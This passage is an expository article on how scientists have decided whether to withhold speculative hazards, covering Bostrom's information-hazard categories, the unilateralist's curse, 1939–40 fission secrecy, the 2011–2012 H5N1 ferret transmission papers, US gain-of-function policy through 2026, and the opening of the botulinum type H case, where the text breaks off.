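# How research communities have decided to withhold speculative but unproven hazards

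## What withholding an unproven hazard involves

Researchers normally publish their results for others to check, but occasionally they keep back all or part of a result for fear that someone will use it to do harm. Biologists, cryptographers, software security researchers and AI developers have all practised this *withholding*. The decision is harder when the harm is not already plain and researchers face an *unproven hazard*, which is a harm that someone has argued or inferred could come from a result, idea or model, but that nobody has demonstrated by the time of the decision.

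The central difficulty is that secrecy also shuts out people who could check whether the danger is real. A claim of danger can rest on a wrong constant or a poor analogy, and outside researchers with different equipment are good at finding such mistakes. While the claim stays private, only insiders can test it, and they are often the people who made it. A false alarm or a false reassurance may then last for years. But publishing the result to get it checked makes it available to everyone, and this cannot be undone.

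Scientists objected to secrecy long before the recent cases. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) is a history of how nuclear physicists tried to censor themselves before and during the Second World War. It found that in the 1930s even the scientists who felt most responsible for the uses of their discoveries hated secrecy. They thought that interfering with open criticism would corrupt science as well as slow it.

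Much of the modern vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He first classified these hazards by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a weapon blueprint, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public. The remaining types are templates (bad examples that others imitate), signalling (what a message reveals about its sender) and evocation (a vivid presentation that sets off unwanted states of mind). His second classification, by effect, covers risks from adversaries and competitors, risks to markets and social organisation, risks of irrationality and error, risks to valued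 experiences (such as a spoiled film plot), risks from information technology, and risks from development.

Sorting hazards by how they are transmitted is probably more useful for someone deciding what to withhold. Cutting details from a paper can considerably reduce a data hazard, but it does little to reduce an idea hazard and can create an attention hazard if people notice the cut. Bostrom's definition fits unproven hazards awkwardly, though, because it sets false information aside, and often nobody yet knows whether the information is true.

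### Levels of evidence

"Unproven" covers a wide range, from a hunch to a strong experiment on a species other than the one at risk. Four levels of evidence are enough to distinguish most cases. Suppose an engineer worries about a pump that delivers drugs to hospital patients.

- **Argued only.** She reads the manual, sees no sign that the pump checks who is sending it commands, and reasons that a stranger could change a dose.
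- **Shown by proxy.** She builds a software model of the pump, and the model obeys a stranger's command. In other fields the proxy may be an animal or a calculation.
- **Shown on the real target.** A pump of the type that hospitals use obeys the command on a workbench, with no patient attached.
- **Harm observed.** A hospital finds that a patient received the wrong dose because someone sent such a command.

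A hazard at either of the lower two levels is unproven. Experts can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a result in the proxy holds for the target. In the H5N1 bird flu dispute of 2011–2012, for example, they disagreed partly about how well results from ferrets apply to people.

The levels describe the kind of support there is for a hazard, not how likely the hazard is. A rigorous mathematical argument can deserve more confidence than a careless experiment on a proxy. Moving a hazard up a level often means doing the work that people fear. The engineer can test a pump on a bench at little risk, but nobody could have shown the full danger of an atomic bomb without building one.

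An *evidence threshold* is the level of evidence at which a person or body decides to withhold a finding, or to stop withholding it. The threshold for withholding can differ from the threshold for release. A laboratory might withhold a finding on the strength of an argument alone, then refuse to publish until someone has disproved the danger by testing the real target. If nobody is running that test, the finding may never be published.

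### Ways of keeping a result back

The most complete way to withhold a possible hazard is not to do the research. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). A pause like this produces no results that could leak, but it also does nothing to establish whether the work is dangerous, beyond what people can settle by discussion.

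Researchers who have already done the work can say nothing, but they lose the credit if someone else publishes the same finding first. A *hash commitment* partly solves this problem. The researcher publishes a short fingerprint computed from the secret document. Anyone who later sees the document can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the document existed, unaltered, when the fingerprint was published, though this doesn't help them judge whether the document is right.

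*Redaction* means publishing the paper without the details needed to repeat the work. Readers still learn that the work can be done, which is sometimes most of what they need. Bostrom noted that merely showing a bomb is possible makes it more likely that somebody will succeed in building one. Redaction also denies honest readers the details they need to replicate the work.

Under an *embargo*, the authors withhold everything until a stated date or event. The best-known version is *coordinated disclosure* in software, where the finder of a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. An embargo suits hazards that somebody can remove. If a hazard has no fix, an embargo only delays the decision about whether to disclose it. *Tiered access* gives the details to vetted people, with more detail for those who show greater need, so at least some outsiders can check the claim. The value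 of that check depends largely on who does the vetting and whether the vetted group includes anyone inclined to disbelieve the claim.

The newest form of withholding uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic proof that someone has something with stated properties, without revealing the thing itself. Sceptics can confirm that the author is not bluffing about those properties, but the proof does not show whether something with them would cause harm in the world.

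### A rough test

One can put the choice as an inequality. Withhold if

p × s × H > C

where p is the chance that the hazard is real, H is the harm if it is, s is the share of that harm which withholding would prevent, and C is what withholding costs in lost checking and delayed defence. H and C have to be in the same units, whatever those are.

Take p = 0.1, H = 1,000 and C = 15. If withholding would prevent a fifth of the harm (s = 0.2), its expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20, which is more than 15, so withholding is worthwhile. Now suppose that several other groups are close to the same result. *Rediscovery*, where someone else independently finds what the first group withheld, cuts s to 0.05. The benefit drops to 5 and withholding is no longer worthwhile, even though the hazard is as likely and as bad as before. With these numbers the break-even value of s is 0.15, so the decision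 depends on a guess about how far behind the competitors are. People debating whether to withhold tend to focus on p and H, but s deserves at least as much attention.

The test leaves out much, including the option of checking whether the hazard is real. Suppose a few trusted outsiders could settle that in private, deducting 2 for the check. One time in ten they would find a real hazard, and withholding would then be worth 0.2 × 1,000 − 15 = 185. Otherwise, the authors could publish. The expected value of checking first is 18.5 − 2 = 16.5, compared with 5 for withholding without a check. Even in the case with rediscovery, where publishing at once beats withholding, the private check is slightly better than either, at 1.5. These figures generously assume that the outsiders make no mistakes and leak nothing. Still, they suggest that it is often better to check first than to choose immediately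 between publishing and withholding.

The inequality also treats s as positive, although it can be negative. Knowing that someone is keeping a secret makes people more interested in it, which is called the *attention effect* or the Streisand effect. Bostrom pointed out that enemies who notice a cover-up may conclude that the hidden idea is worth having and work harder on it. His example of censorship backfiring is *Spycatcher*, a book he considered rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

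C is also hard to express as a single figure because it combines two different losses. Delayed defence does harm mostly if the hazard is real, while the loss to science occurs either way. The test also leaves out who bears these losses and who estimates them. The estimates often come from the discoverer, who may overrate the discovery or badly want to publish it. Published rules for weighing disclosure require much the same judgements in words, and nobody has a reliable way to quantify them.

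### When many people can decide

The test also assumes a single decision-maker. In practice, several teams may have the same result, and any one of them can release it. Bostrom and colleagues called this the *unilateralist's curse*. When many people can each act alone and each judges with some error, the action is taken too often, because the person who most underestimates the harm is the one who acts.

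Suppose that five teams hold a result that is too dangerous to release, and that each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 67%. This can happen even if every team means well.

In the general model, each of N agents sees the true value of an action plus a random error, and acts if the sum is positive. The chance that at least one agent takes a harmful action is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single agent misjudges the action as good. If the action's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, that chance is about 50% with four agents.

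The 67% figure assumes that the teams' errors are independent. If all five teams have read the same mistaken paper, they will tend to be wrong together, and the figure falls towards 20%. This improves the odds on any single result, but it also means that five opinions provide little more information than one.

Letting any one reviewer veto a paper creates the opposite error, suppressing harmless work. If five reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a harmless paper dangerous, and one objection is enough to block it, the paper has a 67% chance of being suppressed. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse of the same problem, and give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example. A field can have both problems at once if its committees block too many harmless papers while laboratories without committees release dangerous ones.

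Majority voting does much better in both directions. With five voters and the same 20% error rate, a majority is wrong about 6% of the time. But people must know what they are voting on, and telling them may be the disclosure in dispute. For agents who cannot talk to each other, Bostrom and colleagues suggest an adjustment borrowed from auctions, where a sensible bidder bids lower because the winner has usually overestimated the prize. Each agent should estimate what release would be worth if everyone else with the result has decided against it. In their worked example, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, an agent should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents, and above 1 if there are four.

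Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge an obvious objection to their general advice to act alone less often, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have voted down. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have told him not to. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past only by offsetting too much deference to authority. An online response, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this admission about history to argue for the opposite view. For unproven hazards, the historical record seems less important than the fact that a committee can later reverse a mistaken veto but not a mistaken release.

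### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

The best-documented early case has most of these features. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried since 1933 that one neutron striking an atom might release two, those two might release four, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists were unenthusiastic, and given the evidence they had some reason to be. In Katja Grace's 2014 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out that no experiment then supported any of Szilard's speculations and that he had the mechanism wrong.

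When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, Leo Szilard at once asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. According to Weart, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and that their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Fermi and Szilard each thought he was the cautious one, because Fermi took caution to mean playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst.

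On 2 February, before anyone had shown that fission releases neutrons, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication and that he might cable later, but no cable came for weeks. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard and did not mention secrecy. In mid-March Joliot's group announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority and had the *Physical Review* delay the American papers.

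On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish the date of discovery, but the journals would delay printing until it was certain that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, manuscripts would go to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Today this would be called an embargo with tiered access. British physicists agreed to the plan, as did Niels Bohr, though he doubted it would work.

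Joliot refused in the first week of April. Weart pieced together the French group's reasons from papers and interviews. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. As far as he and his colleagues knew, the pact's promoters were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and they could hardly believe that everyone would keep to it. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They thought a bomb was many years away, and they expected privately circulated copies to reach Germany anyway. They had also read an American news report that made it look as if the secret was already out, though the report was about a different, harmless kind of neutron.

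A single refusal led the Americans to release their papers. On 22 April, *Nature* printed a French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real prospect. According to Weart, it prompted German scientists to write to the education ministry and the War Office, and a British physicist to warn his own government.

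Physicists returned to secrecy piecemeal. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The figure mattered because a reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, was a candidate. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but the head of their department, George Pegram, sided with Szilard. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper pointing to what would become plutonium. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson had not seen the connection to fission, so they published the first step in producing the same element in the *Physical Review* on 15 June.

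The protests over that paper helped settle the matter. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had proposed that spring that the National Research Council review sensitive papers. According to the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them to a small subcommittee on uranium and told the editors the outcome. Participation was voluntary, and Breit said he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates. Szilard had seen earlier that withholding papers would hurt young physicists without a reputation most, and he had suggested paying them extra. The founders of the review system expected it to be temporary. Wellerstein thinks it was the campaign's most important product, because it grew by stages into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

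For a long time, the carbon measurement looked like proof that withholding results had hindered Germany. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg found that carbon absorbed far too many neutrons, and Germany relied on scarce heavy water instead. Weart wrote that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and *Piles of piles* (2020) still attributed the German decision to Bothe's error.

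Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) undercut this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and concluded that Bothe had judged German graphite correctly. It contained too much boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons, and Germany lacked the high-quality coke to make anything better. American graphite was marginal until physicists found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. The figure Columbia withheld was close to the modern one, though almost certainly by accident, and knowing it would not have given Germany cleaner graphite.

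Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, go further and argue that a German bomb programme never started, so there was little for secrecy to stop. They also report that German scientists learned of the new long-lived element from the McMillan and Abelson paper, which was published despite the effort at secrecy. The historian Mark Walker disagrees with them about how hard the German physicists tried, but both sides accept that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's latest book, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of failure. On this evidence, the secrecy of 1940 probably made little difference to Germany. The better argument for Szilard's plan comes from the spring of 1939, when publication prompted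 German officials to act.

Secrecy did deprive the German side of a check on its results. The army distributed its scientists' reports on a need-to-know basis. A few months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found that the same make of graphite contained boron, which explained much of the absorption Bothe had attributed to carbon. Bothe apparently never learned of this finding directly. Park and colleagues calculate that with Hanle's result and a better value for how carbon scatters neutrons, Bothe would have arrived at almost the same figure for carbon that the Manhattan Project used.

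## The H5N1 transmission papers, 2011–2012

Biology's best-known dispute over withholding results concerned two studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made an altered bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*. Both had experimental results, though in ferrets rather than people, whereas Leo Szilard had only an argument when he first asked physicists to keep quiet.

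This was *gain-of-function research*, in which scientists alter an infectious agent so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new kinds of host. They do this to predict how a virus may evolve and to prepare vaccines and other defences. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. They had probably caught it from birds, since it hardly spread between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread between them more easily. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, both groups were looking for genetic markers of spread in mammals, which public health laboratories could then watch for in wild viruses.

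### Results in ferrets, inferences about people

Kawaoka's virus was a hybrid of H5N1 and an H1N1 flu virus. It spread between ferrets in respiratory droplets and killed none of them, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Fouchier's group altered H5N1 itself. Its virus also spread through the air, and it killed ferrets when researchers put high doses into the windpipe.

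The experiments had shown transmission only in ferrets, so the spread of either virus between people could only be inferred. The inference was reasonable, because ferrets are the usual stand-in for people in studies of flu transmission. It was much harder to infer how many people such a virus would kill, because flu viruses often become more or less lethal as they adapt to a new host.

The most alarming figure in the debate was a death rate of about 60%, based on about 360 deaths among some 600 confirmed human cases of natural H5N1. But confirmed cases leave out people whose illness was too mild for anyone to test, and experts disagreed about how many of these there were. If nine infections went unrecorded for each confirmed one, the same 360 deaths would be out of 6,000 infections, a rate of 6%. Even at that rate, a flu that spread like seasonal flu would be a catastrophe.

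Early accounts also made the experiments sound worse than they were. *Science versus Spin* (Sandman, 2012) traces how the story changed. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, criticised how both sides had argued, and Fouchier in particular. In September 2011 Fouchier told a flu conference in Malta that the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu. *New Scientist* reported from the same talk that it killed ferrets infected from neighbouring cages. In November Fouchier told *Science* that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Erasmus Medical Center went further, announcing on its website that bird flu "spreads more easily among humans than previously thought", which nobody had tested. ABC News reported in January that all 40 ferrets exposed to the virus had died. Sandman found no sign that Fouchier or the medical centre publicly corrected any of this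 in those months.

On 29 February 2012 Fouchier gave a very different account to a panel of the American Society for Microbiology. He said that the virus spread less efficiently than the 2009 pandemic strain, and that none of the seven ferrets that caught it through the air became severely ill. He also said that ferrets that had previously had seasonal flu were protected from severe disease.

Fouchier blamed misquotation and said the original manuscript had made clear that ferrets infected through the air did not die. But Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who had read that manuscript as a government adviser, said, "We were led to believe by the paper that aerosol transmission is also lethal." Sandman suspected hype. Outsiders could not settle the matter because the original manuscript never became public. Secrecy had again made it harder to judge whether an alarm was justified.

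The new account was also less reassuring than it sounded, because it rested on only seven animals. If a third of ferrets infected through the air became severely ill, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no severe illness in seven. The result makes it very unlikely that the virus usually kills ferrets infected this way, but it cannot rule out that it kills a substantial minority, and it is even weaker evidence about people.

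### The request for redaction

In October 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the two papers. The board's members are experts in fields such as microbiology, public health, national security and law enforcement. The board had no legal power over publication. The journals were free to print the papers, and US law did not stop the authors from posting them online.

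In December the board unanimously recommended redaction. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* says the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the experimental data that would let someone repeat the work or make the viruses by other means. The board had never given such advice before. Its main fear was deliberate misuse. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a later review of the field, describes accidents in other laboratories that copied the work as a secondary concern, at least initially. The government adopted the recommendation.

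The board thought governments needed to be warned that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. In Bostrom's terms, it wanted to publish the idea and withhold the data. This makes sense if most of the benefit comes from the warning and most of the danger from the data. But the laboratories that were supposed to watch wild viruses for dangerous changes needed to know which changes to look for, and these were among the details the board wanted removed.

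The recommendation also covered Kawaoka's paper, although that virus was not highly pathogenic. Asia Research News' *The NSABB explains its recommendations for influenza papers* noted that Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, had to explain this in a separate interview with *Nature*. The board most likely included the paper because it was worried about transmission itself. When Fouchier's account of lethality later changed, opponents of publication argued similarly that the two groups had extended the range of species between which H5N1 could spread, and that this was the danger however sick the ferrets became.

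On 20 January 2012 Fouchier and 38 other flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The moratorium did not affect the two papers already written. The researchers extended it repeatedly, and it ended in January 2013.

### Why vetted scientists never got the details separately

*Nature* and *Science* had agreed in principle to redact the papers, provided the US government set up a way to give the full versions to researchers and health officials who needed them. Nobody managed to build this form of tiered access.

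The World Health Organization (WHO) convened a meeting on the papers in Geneva on 16–17 February 2012. Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that the 22 participants, mostly flu researchers, judged need-to-know access impractical. They recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay, during which the WHO would explain the benefits of the work to the public and address fears about its safety. Keim, who attended, was reportedly disappointed, and US officials did not agree with the recommendation. The meeting advised only on the two papers and left the overall risks and benefits of such research to later discussions.

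Sharing the details with only approved readers faced legal and diplomatic obstacles. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* mentions US and Dutch restrictions on exporting sensitive information, which would have applied to sending the details to scientists abroad. The board also came to worry that other countries would think the United States was withholding information useful for public health, and would cooperate less on flu as a result. Some of the people with the best claim to the details worked in countries where the virus was endemic, so a list of approved readers that excluded them would have defeated much of the purpose of sharing them.

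By February many flu researchers had already seen the papers, according to Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought that nobody should have funded the research. He told Butler that restricting the papers would gain little, and in March he predicted that the remaining details would leak online. The share of harm that withholding could prevent, *s* in the rough test above, had been falling since before the board first met. Fouchier also said that the two groups had independently found some of the same mutations, which suggests that other competent teams could have found them too.

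The French physicists of 1939 had made a similar objection to Victor Weisskopf's plan. The 2012 plan might have worked better if somebody had settled the legal questions and chosen the readers before two finished papers were in dispute. Even the board members who voted in March to publish wanted such a system for future cases.

### The second vote

Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, announced at the 29 February panel that the NIH had asked the board to reconvene. Both authors had revised their manuscripts by then. The board met on 29–30 March, heard from the authors and outside experts, and received a classified security briefing.

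NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the test the board applied. The board favoured publishing research without restriction unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant near-term risk to public health, or the risks of misuse were so great that no benefit could justify them. This test requires strong evidence to withhold a paper. A result can be dangerous in the long run and still pass, so long as the paper would not let someone do harm fairly directly and fairly soon.

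All the voting members supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's, with conditions. The majority asked for several scientific clarifications and said the paper should not include any additional information that would enable someone to build a virus both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air between mammals.

Since December, the majority had read the revised manuscripts and been persuaded that the mutations described did not appear to produce a virus with both of those properties. The board had also seen unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild, which made knowing particular mutations look more useful for surveillance and choosing vaccine strains. Kawaoka told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that the board now better understood how few changes separated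 a key protein in circulating viruses from one that supported airborne spread in ferrets. This supports both publishing and withholding the work, because if few changes are needed, monitoring is more urgent, but making the virus deliberately is also easier.

The day before the vote was announced, the US government had also released a new policy for reviewing such research before it began, and the board said the policy had informed its decision. Ebright thought instead that the board had accepted that the information could not be contained. The public has no good way to choose between these explanations. The case for openness rested partly on field data and a security briefing that were both secret when the board voted, so outsiders could not check them.

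The six dissenters drew the opposite conclusion from Fouchier's revised paper. They thought the virus was transmissible through the air and appeared to be as pathogenic as its parent strain, which was known to be highly pathogenic in people. In their view, the paper would immediately and directly help someone who wanted to misuse it. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his group had used less virulent strains.

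They also doubted the benefits. Natural viruses might not evolve along the path the laboratory virus took, and too much attention to its mutations could distract surveillance teams from more important ones. The existing surveillance system was also badly equipped to detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread, so they argued that the full benefits were unlikely to arrive soon.

The two sides held fairly close views on the benefits, since the majority agreed that the ideas about surveillance needed more research. They disagreed mainly about whether the altered virus was still highly pathogenic. Scientists would ordinarily settle such a question with more experiments, but that meant making and testing more of the virus during a moratorium on that work.

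In a leaked letter, Michael Osterholm, one of the six, accused NIH officials of holding an unbalanced meeting, with an agenda and speakers that would lead the board to reverse itself. He also said that the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the wider policy questions. The NIH replied that it had designed the agenda to give the manuscripts and new data the most rigorous scientific review possible, with flu experts and an in-depth security briefing. Both statements appear in CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). CIDRAP disclosed that Osterholm directed the centre that publishes it.

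The complaint deserves some weight even if nobody at the NIH acted in bad faith. The NIH had paid for the research, chose who would speak about it and received the board's advice. The people best qualified to explain the data were flu researchers, many of whom had an interest in continuing to publish such work. A formally independent review board can still rely on the funder and the authors for most of its information.

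### The Dutch export licence

The NIH's director, Francis Collins, accepted the board's advice in April. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) said that the findings had clear value for pandemic preparedness and had to reach those who could use them. His decision ended official US opposition to publication, but the Dutch government maintained that Fouchier needed an export permit to send the revised manuscript to *Science*. In mid-April Fouchier said he would submit it without one.

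This was the only time in the dispute that a government claimed legal power to stop publication, and it used an export law rather than a law about dangerous research. Fouchier's threat also clearly illustrated how the unilateralist's curse can arise, because one author could have made alone a decision on which two governments, two journals and an advisory board had spent months. The Dutch government granted a licence later in April. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's on 21 June 2012.

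### How the decision has held up

Nobody has publicly linked an attack or an outbreak to either paper. This is only mild evidence for the majority's view that the data would not enable misuse in the near term, because the feared event was always unlikely in any given year. If publication had added a 1% chance of a catastrophe over the following fourteen years, there would still be a 99% chance of seeing none by now, and the decision could still have been a bad one because the harm would have been enormous.

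The benefits are also hard to determine. The idea of using markers had some basis, since the mutations in Fouchier's virus had all turned up in natural bird flu strains, though not all in the same strain (Lewis and colleagues, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*). When H5N1 spread through dairy cattle in the United States from 2024, laboratories checked virus samples from cows and farm workers for changes associated with adaptation to mammals. But scientists had known about some of those changes before 2012, so it is difficult to say how much the two papers added.

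Veterinarians noticed the outbreak because cows were ill and producing less milk, not because of the markers. Tests identified the virus in March 2024, after it had probably been spreading in cattle for months. This was not the airborne human flu that the board had in mind, but it fits the dissenters' point that knowing what to look for is of limited use if nobody is taking samples. The papers seem to have helped more with interpreting samples than with early detection.

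The board had also feared that publication would encourage more laboratories to take up the work, making an accident more likely. Malakoff and Enserink (2013) reported in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* that researchers were resuming H5N1 experiments after the moratorium ended. Later that year, Fouchier, Kawaoka and others announced plans for gain-of-function work on H7N9, another bird flu. Most of these researchers had already been doing such work, so it is doubtful that redacting two papers would have stopped them, though funding decisions had a much better chance of doing so.

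The dispute probably did draw more attention to the research. A talk at a specialist conference became international news, and in much of the coverage people explained why the virus was so dangerous. The board was not solely responsible, because Fouchier's own descriptions had attracted some of that attention before anyone proposed withholding anything. The reversal did not end redaction in biology. In 2013, researchers who believed they had discovered a new botulinum toxin withheld its sequence.

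### US rules from 2012 to 2026

The board's most lasting conclusion was that dangerous research should be identified before it begins, rather than when a manuscript is ready to print. US policy has mostly followed this advice. The government has focused on deciding which experiments to fund and has done little about dangerous results that already exist.

The policy of 29 March 2012 required federal agencies to review research on 15 pathogens and toxins for *dual-use* risk, meaning that the results could be used for both protection and attack. Agencies could ask for changes to an experiment, request voluntary redaction, classify the work or withdraw funding. Fauci said that the NIH had found fewer than ten projects that needed further risk management. Ebright called the rules "a tremendous step forward" but saw no independent check on the agencies applying them. In February 2013 the government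 added further requirements for funding H5N1 experiments. The retired judge Susan Ehrlich concluded in *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus about how to oversee dual-use research.

Accidents affected US policy more than the papers did. In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1 samples. That October the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services issued rules for deciding whether to fund such work. Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz thought the rules' principles were reasonable but the review process was too weak, according to a summary of their assessment by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

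The next revision came in May 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described a policy that sent more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. The policy merged the rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of US oversight, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) for *The New York Times*, but complained that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky research it reviewed. The 2012 dispute had raised the same problem, because outsiders can't judge how well decisions are made about risky work that is kept secret.

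About a year later, in May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that called for a replacement policy and an end to federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The NIH ended its support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, a 2026 article carried by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, put the number of paused projects at 40, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, which makes it an odd target for a rule aimed at pandemics.

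The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced the 2024 policy on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible and changing its host range, so the Fouchier and Kawaoka experiments would very probably fall under the ban today. Research that might produce one of the outcomes, but does not meet the policy's definition of dangerous research, must go to a single independent review body before it can receive funding.

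The policy defines the evidence threshold for that review unusually explicitly. Research has the "potential" for a listed outcome if relevant experts would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but a result that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. An argument can therefore be enough to trigger review, without an experiment on a proxy. This threshold is lower than the one the board used in March 2012, though the two apply to different decisions.

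The policy is much weaker on publication. A researcher who unexpectedly produces a dangerous result has to stop and report it within 24 hours. Plans to reduce risk can include warning journals before submission, and institutions should avoid releasing information that compromises national security. But the policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review for such manuscripts, and it does not create the controlled-access system that all the board's members wanted in 2012. The ban also does not cover privately funded research, though institutions that receive federal life sciences money must identify and report such work.

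Reactions were mixed. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quoted the American Society for Microbiology as saying that shutting down such broadly defined research would weaken the response to future outbreaks. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reported that Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thought officials could apply the wording in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive".

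Much therefore depends on the detailed guidance, which agencies were due to issue by mid-November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects paused until the agency set its own requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes and advised its researchers to keep watching for the guidance.

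## The botulinum toxin called type H, 2013–2015

The H5N1 dispute ended without a system for giving sensitive details only to vetted scientists, and there was still none at the time of biology's next well-known redaction. On 7 October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers online about a botulinum toxin that, as far as its discoverers could tell, no available antitoxin could stop. The discoverers left the toxin's gene sequence out of the papers. Fourteen months later, government scientists published the sequence after learning that an existing antitoxin worked.

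The bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* makes botulinum toxin, which causes paralysis by blocking signals from nerves and is the most poisonous substance known. Biologists had identified seven types, A to G, the last around 1970. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, which contain antibodies that bind to the toxin and disable it. An antitoxin against one type generally does not work against the others, so a new type could cause untreatable disease. People have also long worried that the toxin could be used as a weapon, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins in case of an attack.

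The new toxin came from a baby who survived botulism. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health found that the baby's strain made two toxins, ordinary type B and a smaller amount of one the team named type H. Jason Barash and Arnon described the discovery in one paper. *Molecular characterization of a novel botulinum neurotoxin type H gene* (Dover, Barash and colleagues, 2014) described the gene without printing its sequence.

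### The mouse test

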